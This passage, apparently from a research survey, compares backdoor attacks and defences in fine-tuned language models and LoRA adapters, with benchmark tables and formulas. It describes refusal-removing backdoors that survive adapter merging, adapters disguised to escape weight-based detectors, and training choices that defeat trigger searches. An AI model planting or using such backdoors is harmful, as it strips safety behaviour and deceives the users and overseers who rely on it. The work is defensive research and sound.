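The retest confirms the original results in two rows, both for POR on film reviews. Obliviate worked better with adapters than with LoRA in all four comparisons, and with LoRA it had no effect on POR in the news task. This may be because an adapter layer processes every vector that passes between two parts of the model, while a LoRA modifies only chosen matrices, and only in a few directions.

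The difference between the two studies is more likely to come from tuning than from how they counted successes. Li and colleagues used a less demanding measure, so the counting can hardly explain it. In the retest, clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points in one LoRA run and by 0.1 in another, so judged by the original rule, the defence was probably too strong in some runs and too weak in others.

Kim and colleagues also modified POR to resist both parts of the defence, but its ASR with Obliviate was still only 5–11%. Backdoors aimed at a known task were harder to remove if their trigger was a style (15–22% ASR) or a sentence structure (31–43%) rather than a word (2–3%). All these tests used BERT-sized classifiers, so they don't show whether Obliviate would protect a large text generator.

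### Backdoors that survive merging

A user can combine several LoRAs, such as one for mathematics and one for programming, by adding or averaging their updates. A backdoor in one of them can survive the merge. In an experiment in *LoRATK* (2024), a backdoor that inserted chosen content still worked 55% of the time after its adapter was merged with a clean one. The rate for two clean adapters was zero.

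Merging weakens a backdoor most when both adapters change the same matrices, because the two updates mix. In the version of LoRATK that Li and colleagues tested, the backdoor changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while the useful adapter changes only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Merging therefore leaves both updates unchanged. The attacker can train one such backdoor and combine it with many popular adapters without further training, and people will download the result for the useful skill.

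Li and colleagues tested a backdoor of this kind that removes refusals. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, the refusal rate on 99 harmful prompts fell from 98–99% before the merge to 9–10% after it. Accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions changed by about one point.

The three-billion-parameter Llama instruct model had an ASR of 95–96%, but this is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the model had refused at most 2% of these prompts beforehand. Li and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to weak safety training. However, the same model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in two of their other tests, so something about these prompts may explain it instead. The paper also doesn't report how often the merged models refused without the trigger, so the Qwen result shows that merging can remove a model's refusals, but not that the model complies only when the trigger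 is present.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA is a repair for adapters that needs no training and no data. It requires a base model and the instruct model made from it, and treats the difference between their weights as the direction of safety training:

$$V = W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}} .$$

For each layer, Safe LoRA computes the cosine similarity between the adapter's update and this direction. Where the similarity is low, it replaces the update with its projection onto the subspace defined by $V$. For example, with a safety direction of (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6, and its projection is (3, 0).

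Li and colleagues applied this to the backdoored half of the LoRATK adapters before merging, using two kinds of trigger in each model. In the Llama model, the ASR fell from 95.0% to 90.9% for one trigger and from 96.0% to 92.9% for the other. In the Qwen model, it stayed at 90.9% for one trigger and fell from 89.9% to 86.9% for the other. The largest reduction, 4.04 points, is four of the 99 prompts.

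Li and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly changes the attention layers. If so, $V$ would contain little information about safety in the feed-forward layers, where the backdoor sits, and projecting onto it there would not separate harmful changes from useful ones. This is plausible, but they did not measure how $V$ differs between the two kinds of layer. Alternatively, $V$ may be too broad in every layer, because an instruct model also learns to follow instructions. The changes from a backdoor that makes the model comply with requests might be quite similar to the changes from that part of its training.

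### Detectors that examine only the weights

A website that hosts thousands of adapters cannot easily run each one on enough prompts to find an unknown trigger, but it can examine their weights. *PEFTGuard* (2024) describes a detector that arranges an adapter's matrices from all layers into one large array and passes it to a neural network, which labels the adapter clean or backdoored. The paper also introduces a collection of 13,300 adapters for training and testing the detector, covering five kinds of PEFT and various attacks and base models.

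*PEFTGuard* reports that, for LoRAs on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its detector was 100% accurate on two sets of instruction data with toxic backdoors. On news headlines, accuracy was 100% for RIPPLES and style triggers, 99.3% for syntax triggers and 98.3% for inserted sentences. According to Li and colleagues, the detector also worked without retraining on attacks, PEFT methods and LoRA ranks missing from its training set. It does not transfer to a new base-model architecture because its input has a fixed size. A host would need to train it on a new set of clean and backdoored adapters for each architecture.

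An attacker can also disguise a poisoned adapter by blending it with a clean one. The CBA attack does this and keeps the clean values for the neurons that matter most to the adapter's task. Li and colleagues report that PEFTGuard detected none of the resulting adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much simpler detector. They expect the rule "if the trigger appears, give this output" to dominate a poisoned update, so that most of its strength lies in one direction. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$ of the update measure its strength in each direction. From them, the detector computes the share of the largest value and the entropy of all the shares:

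$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j \pi_j\log\pi_j,\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t\sigma_t}.$$

For example, singular values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.71. Values of 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2 give a share of 0.3 and an entropy of 1.38. The detector adds three statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. It computes all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer and combines the 20 numbers with logistic regression, a standard method for weighting evidence in a yes-or-no decision.

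Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. Each detector correctly classified 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates as those used for calibration, which made the test less demanding. With only 50 clean adapters per test, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms on a website with 100,000 clean adapters.

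The most informative statistic differed between model families. Used alone, kurtosis had an average AUROC of 98% in Llama but 79% in Gemma, where entropy did best. The overall size of the update was the least informative of the five statistics in every family, at 57–61%. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. That study examined 196 matrices in each adapter, and all the adapters were for one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

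The disagreement suggests that these detectors respond partly to how particular researchers trained their adapters, not just to properties that all backdoors share. Longer training or a higher learning rate can also produce a large update without a backdoor. Obliviate deliberately enlarges the weights, so a detector that relies on size might flag an adapter trained with that defence.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector. Evading it might be easy, because it examines only attention matrices, and in a merged LoRATK adapter those matrices contain only the update from the genuine, useful adapter.

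## Defences tested in more than one setting, 2022 to 2026

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their adapter detector on the two triggers they had used to calibrate it. The designers of most defences likewise choose the attacks and models for the first test. Several projects have since compared attacks or defences under shared conditions, and one has tested defences on attacks they were not designed for.

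### Two benchmarks for large language models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attacks on six models in more than 200 experiments. The largest comparison used LoRA to plant five kinds of trigger in four chat models. For backdoors designed to remove refusals, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. The ranges cover the five triggers.

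| Model | Untampered | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21 | 27–38 | 82–88 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 11 | 9–12 | 84–96 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 34 | 32–38 | 79–88 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 84 | 51–62 | 86–94 |

The backdoor is clearest in the second row, where the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The untampered Mistral model already complied with 84% of the requests, so most of the poisoned version's high ASR is its original behaviour. A repair that restored the original Mistral model exactly would therefore appear to have failed. Training on the poisoned data made Mistral safer without the trigger, presumably because the data also contained refusals.

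The choice of trigger mattered more when the target was a slanted answer. A single rare word produced that answer on 65–92% of triggered inputs, while a trigger based on the year 2024 did so on 5–13%. A low attack success rate (ASR) after a defence is therefore little evidence that the defence worked unless the ASR before it is also known.

*BackdoorLLM* also includes seven defences and concludes that existing methods are largely ineffective, particularly against refusal-removal backdoors. This conclusion predates the dummy-backdoor defence by Iwahana and colleagues, which did much better in separate tests on models of similar size.

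Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) concentrated on attacks in *ELBA-Bench*, running more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 language models. They concluded that attacks using PEFT consistently beat attacks through the prompt in classification. Their figures for the smaller Llama 2 model support this on three of four tasks. On encyclopedia topics, the average ASR was 87% for the seven PEFT attacks and 23% for the four prompt attacks. The gap was narrower in spam detection (90% against 75%), and the averages were about the same on film reviews (75% against 76%).

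Some of the highest attack success rates (ASRs) in *ELBA-Bench* come from models that no longer classify clean inputs accurately. In the larger Llama 2 model, four attacks on a spam filter had an ASR of 100% but a clean accuracy of 50–58%. A model that gave every message the target label would score about the same on a balanced test set.

The benchmark also measures how often a false trigger activates the backdoor. The composite attack is meant to need two triggers at once, but false triggers activated it on 99% of tweets in the smaller Llama 2 model and on all tweets in Mistral. Such an imprecise backdoor should be easier to find by trigger inversion, so a defence tested only on imprecise backdoors may do worse against a careful attacker.

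### Changing how a backdoor is trained

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find by changing only how intensely the model learns from the poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in RoBERTa on film reviews and a hate-speech dataset, with rare words, sentences and syntax as triggers.

| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | End of training | ASR, in percent |
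|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 75–98 |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data | 75–100 |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reaches 70% | 74–91 |

PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier are backdoor detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger. The meta-classifier computes simple statistics of each layer's weights and compares them with those of 100 models that the defender has trained, half of them with backdoors. On 140 models from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta-classifier each found 69%.

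Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, the meta-classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 91% and 95% throughout, so a user would not have noticed a problem.

Conservative training defeats a trigger search because the loss at the trigger is high (about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training). The search can still reach the trigger, but the result doesn't look like a backdoor. Aggressive training defeats the search because the model responds to the exact trigger and to almost nothing near it, so the gradient around the trigger is close to zero and can't guide the search. Aggressive training also moves the weights far from those of the models the defender used to train the meta-classifier.

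The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on film reviews and its results there could hardly get worse. However, these tests used one small model and did not measure false alarms under the new conditions. Yan and colleagues suggest training meta-classifiers on backdoors of varying intensity, which might restore much of the lost accuracy, but they did not test this.

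### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI tested detectors more strictly, because research teams submitted them to government evaluators, who ran them on models the teams had not had access to. The programme began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence community. A second phase, from 2022, added more kinds of models and the task of repairing them.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two main strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set of similar models. It is much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the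 models grew.

Neither strategy was easy to transfer between domains. A technique that worked for image recognition often failed for language, and the teams needed considerable work to adapt even the same general idea. The evaluators also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers. These shortcuts complicate detection, because a search may find a real weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with.

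Reese and colleagues regard the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep some of its vulnerability. They also describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for large language models. That is too sweeping for backdoors with a fixed output, which BAIT detects well, but closer to the truth for triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context, which the paper emphasises.

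### BEAT on the backdoors it was designed for

The 2026 survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues contains the clearest test of whether defences transfer between settings. One of the defences they tested in a new setting was BEAT, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probe before You Talk*. BEAT filters inputs to protect against backdoors that remove a model's refusals, and the defender needs only to send text to the model and read its answers.

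BEAT uses a known harmful request, called the probe, which the model normally refuses. It places each incoming request after the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. An ordinary request rarely changes the refusal. A triggered request switches off refusal for the whole prompt, so the model starts to comply with the probe too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the probe from a pool of harmful requests by taking the one that gets the most consistent answers.
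2. Sample ten answers to the probe alone, keeping only about the first ten words of each, since refusals normally come at the start.
3. Sample ten answers to the probe followed by the incoming request.
4. Convert all the answers to vectors, measure the distance between the two sets, and flag the request if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other:

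$$D=\min_{F}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\,d(Y_i,Y'_j),\qquad \sum_j f_{ij}=\sum_i f_{ij}=\frac1K,\quad f_{ij}\ge 0 .$$

Here $Y_i$ and $Y'_j$ are the answers without and with the incoming request, $K$ is 10, $d$ is the cosine distance between two answers, and $f_{ij}$ is the share of weight moved from one to the other. Suppose every refusal has the same vector, every compliant answer has another, and the distance between them is 0.8. If the refusal rate is $p$ for the probe alone and $p'$ with the request added, the formula reduces to

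$$D=0.8\,|p-p'| .$$

A request that lowers the refusal rate from 100% to 90% scores 0.08, and one that lowers it to 10% scores 0.72.

Yi and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger in Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, and five backdoors planted through human feedback in Llama 2, each with two sets of harmful requests, for 28 tests in all. The defence's AUROC averaged 99.6% and ranged from 98.4% to 100%, and its TPR at 5% FPR was 100% in every test. In the first three models, ONION caught 60–87% of requests whose trigger was a phrase or long sentence, but at most 4% of those with a single-word trigger.

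BEAT also did fairly well when the trigger was a sentence structure, even though one might expect adding the probe to disrupt that structure. Its AUROC was 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three.

### BEAT on other backdoors

Li and colleagues then tested BEAT against EmbedX, a backdoor that makes a classifier give the wrong label. EmbedX first optimises a vector, called a soft trigger, that need not correspond to any word. It then fine-tunes the classifier to link this vector to the target label. Finally, it aligns the embeddings of several ordinary tokens, such as "cf", with the vector, so that any of them works as a trigger. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% in all 18 tests.

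BEAT was also tested on BackdoorUnalign, the backdoor that uses a Shakespearean trigger to remove a model's refusals. The table gives the AUROC in percent, with the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate in brackets.

| Model | EmbedX, film reviews | EmbedX, news headlines | BackdoorUnalign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, base | 79.7 (0) | 34.0 (0) | 38.6 (2) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, base | 50.8 (0) | 54.9 (2) | 4.2 (0) |
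| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, instruct | not tested | not tested | 74.4 (2) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, base | 80.5 (0) | 92.6 (1) | 9.9 (0) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, instruct | not tested | not tested | 49.2 (0) |

BEAT had a high AUROC for Qwen on news headlines but was useless in practice. Triggered headlines scored 0.220 on average and clean ones 0.023, but a few clean headlines must have scored higher than nearly all the triggered ones.

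EmbedX breaks the assumption behind BEAT. Its trigger changes a label and should not affect whether the model refuses a harmful request, so $p$ and $p'$ stay about the same. Li and colleagues' explanation is convincing, but the experiment changed the type of model as well as the backdoor. The EmbedX models were all base models, which may have refused too few requests for BEAT to work even with a suitable backdoor.

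The failure on BackdoorUnalign needs a different explanation, because BEAT was designed for this type of backdoor. Yi and colleagues had tested a long trigger of the same kind and obtained an AUROC between 99.7% and 100% in larger models.

In two base models, triggered requests scored lower than clean ones, the reverse of what was expected. Reversing the rule would turn an AUROC of 4.2% into 95.8%. But a defender wouldn't know when to reverse it, because the rule worked in the expected direction in the three-billion-parameter instruct model, and finding the right direction for a new model would require known triggered inputs.

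Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to a lack of safety training in base models. This explanation fits the smallest Llama model, which complied with nearly every harmful request anyway, but not the two models with reversed scores. In the same study's tests of repairs, the backdoored Qwen base model refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, and the larger Llama base model refused 88–96% of them, so BEAT should have had plenty of refusals to measure in both models.

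The order of the requests might be responsible instead, because a small model may be influenced more by the last request in a prompt than by the probe before it. If the clean inputs were ordinary questions, the model might have answered them. Those answers would look very different from a refusal and produce a high score. Triggered harmful requests might still have led to refusals in some cases, and so to lower scores. Reading the sampled answers would show whether this happened.

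### Two repairs for a refusal-removal backdoor

The same study includes repairs. Antidote prunes a model after fine-tuning to remove the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. The defender runs harmful requests and answers through the model and gives each weight the score

$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2 ,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ measures the strength of the input it receives. A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 4 scores 2.0, more than a weight of 1.5 with an input strength of 1. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in a single step.

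Safe LoRA instead changes the adapter by projecting part of its update onto the direction of safety training. Li and colleagues applied both methods to BackdoorUnalign. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each model complied with before and after the repair.

| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, no trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
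| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, base | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, base | 64 → 98 | 4 → 88 | 74 → 62 | 12 → 14 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, instruct | 84 → 44 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 70 | 0 → 2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, base | 70 → 70 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 36 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, instruct | 4 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Antidote nearly halved the attack success rate in the Llama instruct model but raised it from 64% to 98% in the corresponding base model. The base model also stopped refusing requests that lacked the trigger. Antidote's pruning may have removed the weights the model needed to refuse, or damaged the model so badly that it wrote nonsense. This test can count nonsense as compliance.

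Safe LoRA was more consistent. It lowered the ASR in four of the five models and did little harm elsewhere. It worked best on the Qwen base model, though the trigger still worked on more than a third of requests. The other three reductions were four to six requests out of 50.

The strength of the backdoors also varied between experiments. In the Qwen instruct model, BackdoorUnalign had an ASR of 56% in the earlier test of safety training, 8% before Safe LoRA and 4% before Antidote. The backdoor was so weak before these two repairs that the last row provides almost no evidence of how well either works.

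All five models have one to four billion parameters and were chosen to run on two consumer graphics cards. Li and colleagues reran the methods in a common framework but kept core settings from the original papers, which had often used larger models. Better tuning might therefore improve the results. The experiments are good evidence that these defences do not automatically work in a new setting, but weaker evidence of how well they could work there.

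### Defences against EmbedX

Antidote and Safe LoRA were even less likely to work against EmbedX, because both are designed to find changes related to safety and EmbedX changes labels. The next table gives the results for Safe LoRA in percent, averaged over three trigger tokens.

| Model | Task | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Film reviews | 100 → 100 | 95.5 → 93.0 |
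| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | News headlines | 100 → 0 | 90.5 → 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Film reviews | 100 → 51.2 | 94.5 → 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | News headlines | 100 → 80.2 | 91.5 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Film reviews | 100 → 100 | 96.0 → 96.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | News headlines | 100 → 99.8 | 90.0 → 58.0 |

Safe LoRA removed the backdoor completely in one case, but accuracy fell by seven points. In the case shown in the last row, it badly damaged the classifier and left the backdoor intact.

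Antidote had almost no effect in the Llama models. In Qwen, it lowered the ASR by 37 points on news headlines and 55 points on encyclopedia topics, but clean accuracy on those tasks was only about 50% even before pruning. BEEAR, which searches for a shift in internal activations, lowered the ASR only from 100% to 82% in the EmbedX paper, according to Li and colleagues.

Li and colleagues conclude that both Antidote and Safe LoRA fail because the backdoor is in the embedding layer, which neither method changes. This can only be part of the reason, because fine-tuning with a form of LoRA creates the link from the soft trigger to the label, and Safe LoRA does change the resulting adapter. Safe LoRA's one complete success suggests that breaking this link can be enough to stop the attack, even if the altered embeddings remain.

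Three other defences prepare a model before fine-tuning. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe when its internal representations shift. RepNoise turns the model's representations of harmful content into noise, so later training cannot easily use them. BackdoorAlign plants a protective backdoor, triggered by a secret prefix, that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Li and colleagues applied each defence to three base models and then attacked the models with EmbedX on film reviews. Of the 27 attack success rates, 24 were 100% and three were 98%. They attribute this to EmbedX bypassing the layers these defences protect, but EmbedX's fine-tuning stage makes that doubtful. A simpler explanation is that the defences protect a model's refusals, which play no part in sentiment classification.

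The same three defences had mixed results against BadEdit, which edits weights directly. The attack was weak in these models, with an ASR of at most 40%. On news headlines in the three-billion-parameter Llama model, BackdoorAlign reduced the ASR from 40% to 0% and RepNoise left it unchanged. On film reviews in the smallest model, Vaccine raised the ASR from 21% to 40%.

### Undetectable backdoors

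In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient test can find, which limits what any detector can achieve. Yan and colleagues cite this result but note that it holds under specific assumptions.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check with a public key. Suppose an input consists of a main part $m$ and a small part $s$, such as the least significant digits of some pixels. The attacker replaces the original model $f$ with

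$$\tilde f(m,s)=\begin{cases}y_t & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ f(m,s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoored model differs from the clean one only on inputs with a valid signature. A defender who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and cryptographers assume this is infeasible. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

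A second construction keeps the backdoor hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and training data, but it covers a narrower class of models, those whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that hides a secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction changes the output. Telling this distribution from the one an honest trainer would use would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

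These proofs show that some backdoors can evade every efficient test of a given kind, but they do not show that typical backdoors do. The second construction does not cover a pretrained language model that an attacker has fine-tuned, and fine-tuning often leaves traces that a detector can use. Both constructions require control over the model or its training, so an attacker who can only contribute data cannot use them.

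A backdoor that nobody can detect in advance may become visible when the attacker uses it. CleanGen, for example, could in principle catch the change in the output without first finding the trigger. Small random changes to each input could also invalidate a signature, unless the attacker has made the signature tolerant of errors.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every attacker without some assumption about the attack, unless the number of possible inputs is very small. Detectors can still succeed where their assumptions hold, as BEAT does when a trigger switches off refusals.

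In practice, an attacker may be able to break those assumptions without cryptography. Yan and colleagues evaded detectors by changing the learning rate, the poisoning rate and the length of training.

### Results by setting

The table below sorts the evidence by defence family and setting. A method counts as unchanged if it worked in its original setting or moved to another without a redesign. "Worked" means it caught or removed most of the backdoor in the named test, and "not tested" means only that no study discussed so far tested the method in that setting.

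| Family | Fine-tuned classifiers | Models that output numbers | Few-shot learners | Text generators | PEFT and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Worked unchanged: spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues | Failed: spectral signatures. Worked after adaptation: TimeGuard. Both Nguyen and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Filtering inputs | Failed: BEAT against EmbedX, Li and colleagues | Failed: STRIP, Nguyen and colleagues | Failed: STRIP. Worked after adaptation: MDP. Both *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners* | Worked unchanged: BEAT in larger models, Yi and colleagues. Failed: BEAT in small models, Li and colleagues | Worked after adaptation: PSIM on rare words, Zhao and colleagues |
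| Trigger inversion | Worked unchanged: PICCOLO on TrojAI models, Yan and colleagues | Worked after adaptation: DRMGuard, Du and colleagues | Failed: Neural Cleanse against FLBA, Liu and colleagues | Worked after adaptation: BAIT, Shen and colleagues | Not tested |
| Analysing weights | Worked unchanged on TrojAI models, failed after aggressive training: meta-classifier, Yan and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Worked after adaptation: *PEFTGuard* |
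| Repairing weights | Worked unchanged: fine-pruning on faces, Liu and colleagues | Failed: fine-pruning. Worked unchanged: plain fine-tuning. Both Du and colleagues | Worked unchanged: fine-tuning, Kandpal and colleagues. Failed: fine-tuning against FLBA, Liu and colleagues | Worked after adaptation: dummy backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues | Worked after adaptation: Obliviate, Kim and colleagues. Failed: Safe LoRA against LoRATK, Li and colleagues |
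| Checking outputs during generation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Worked unchanged: CleanGen, Yuetai Li and colleagues | Not tested |

Some entries are better supported than others. When Li and colleagues retested Obliviate, it removed most of the backdoor in six of eight cases and failed in the other two. Plain fine-tuning succeeded twice, both times under favourable conditions. One test had plenty of clean photographs, and the other used a backdoor that was not built to survive further training.
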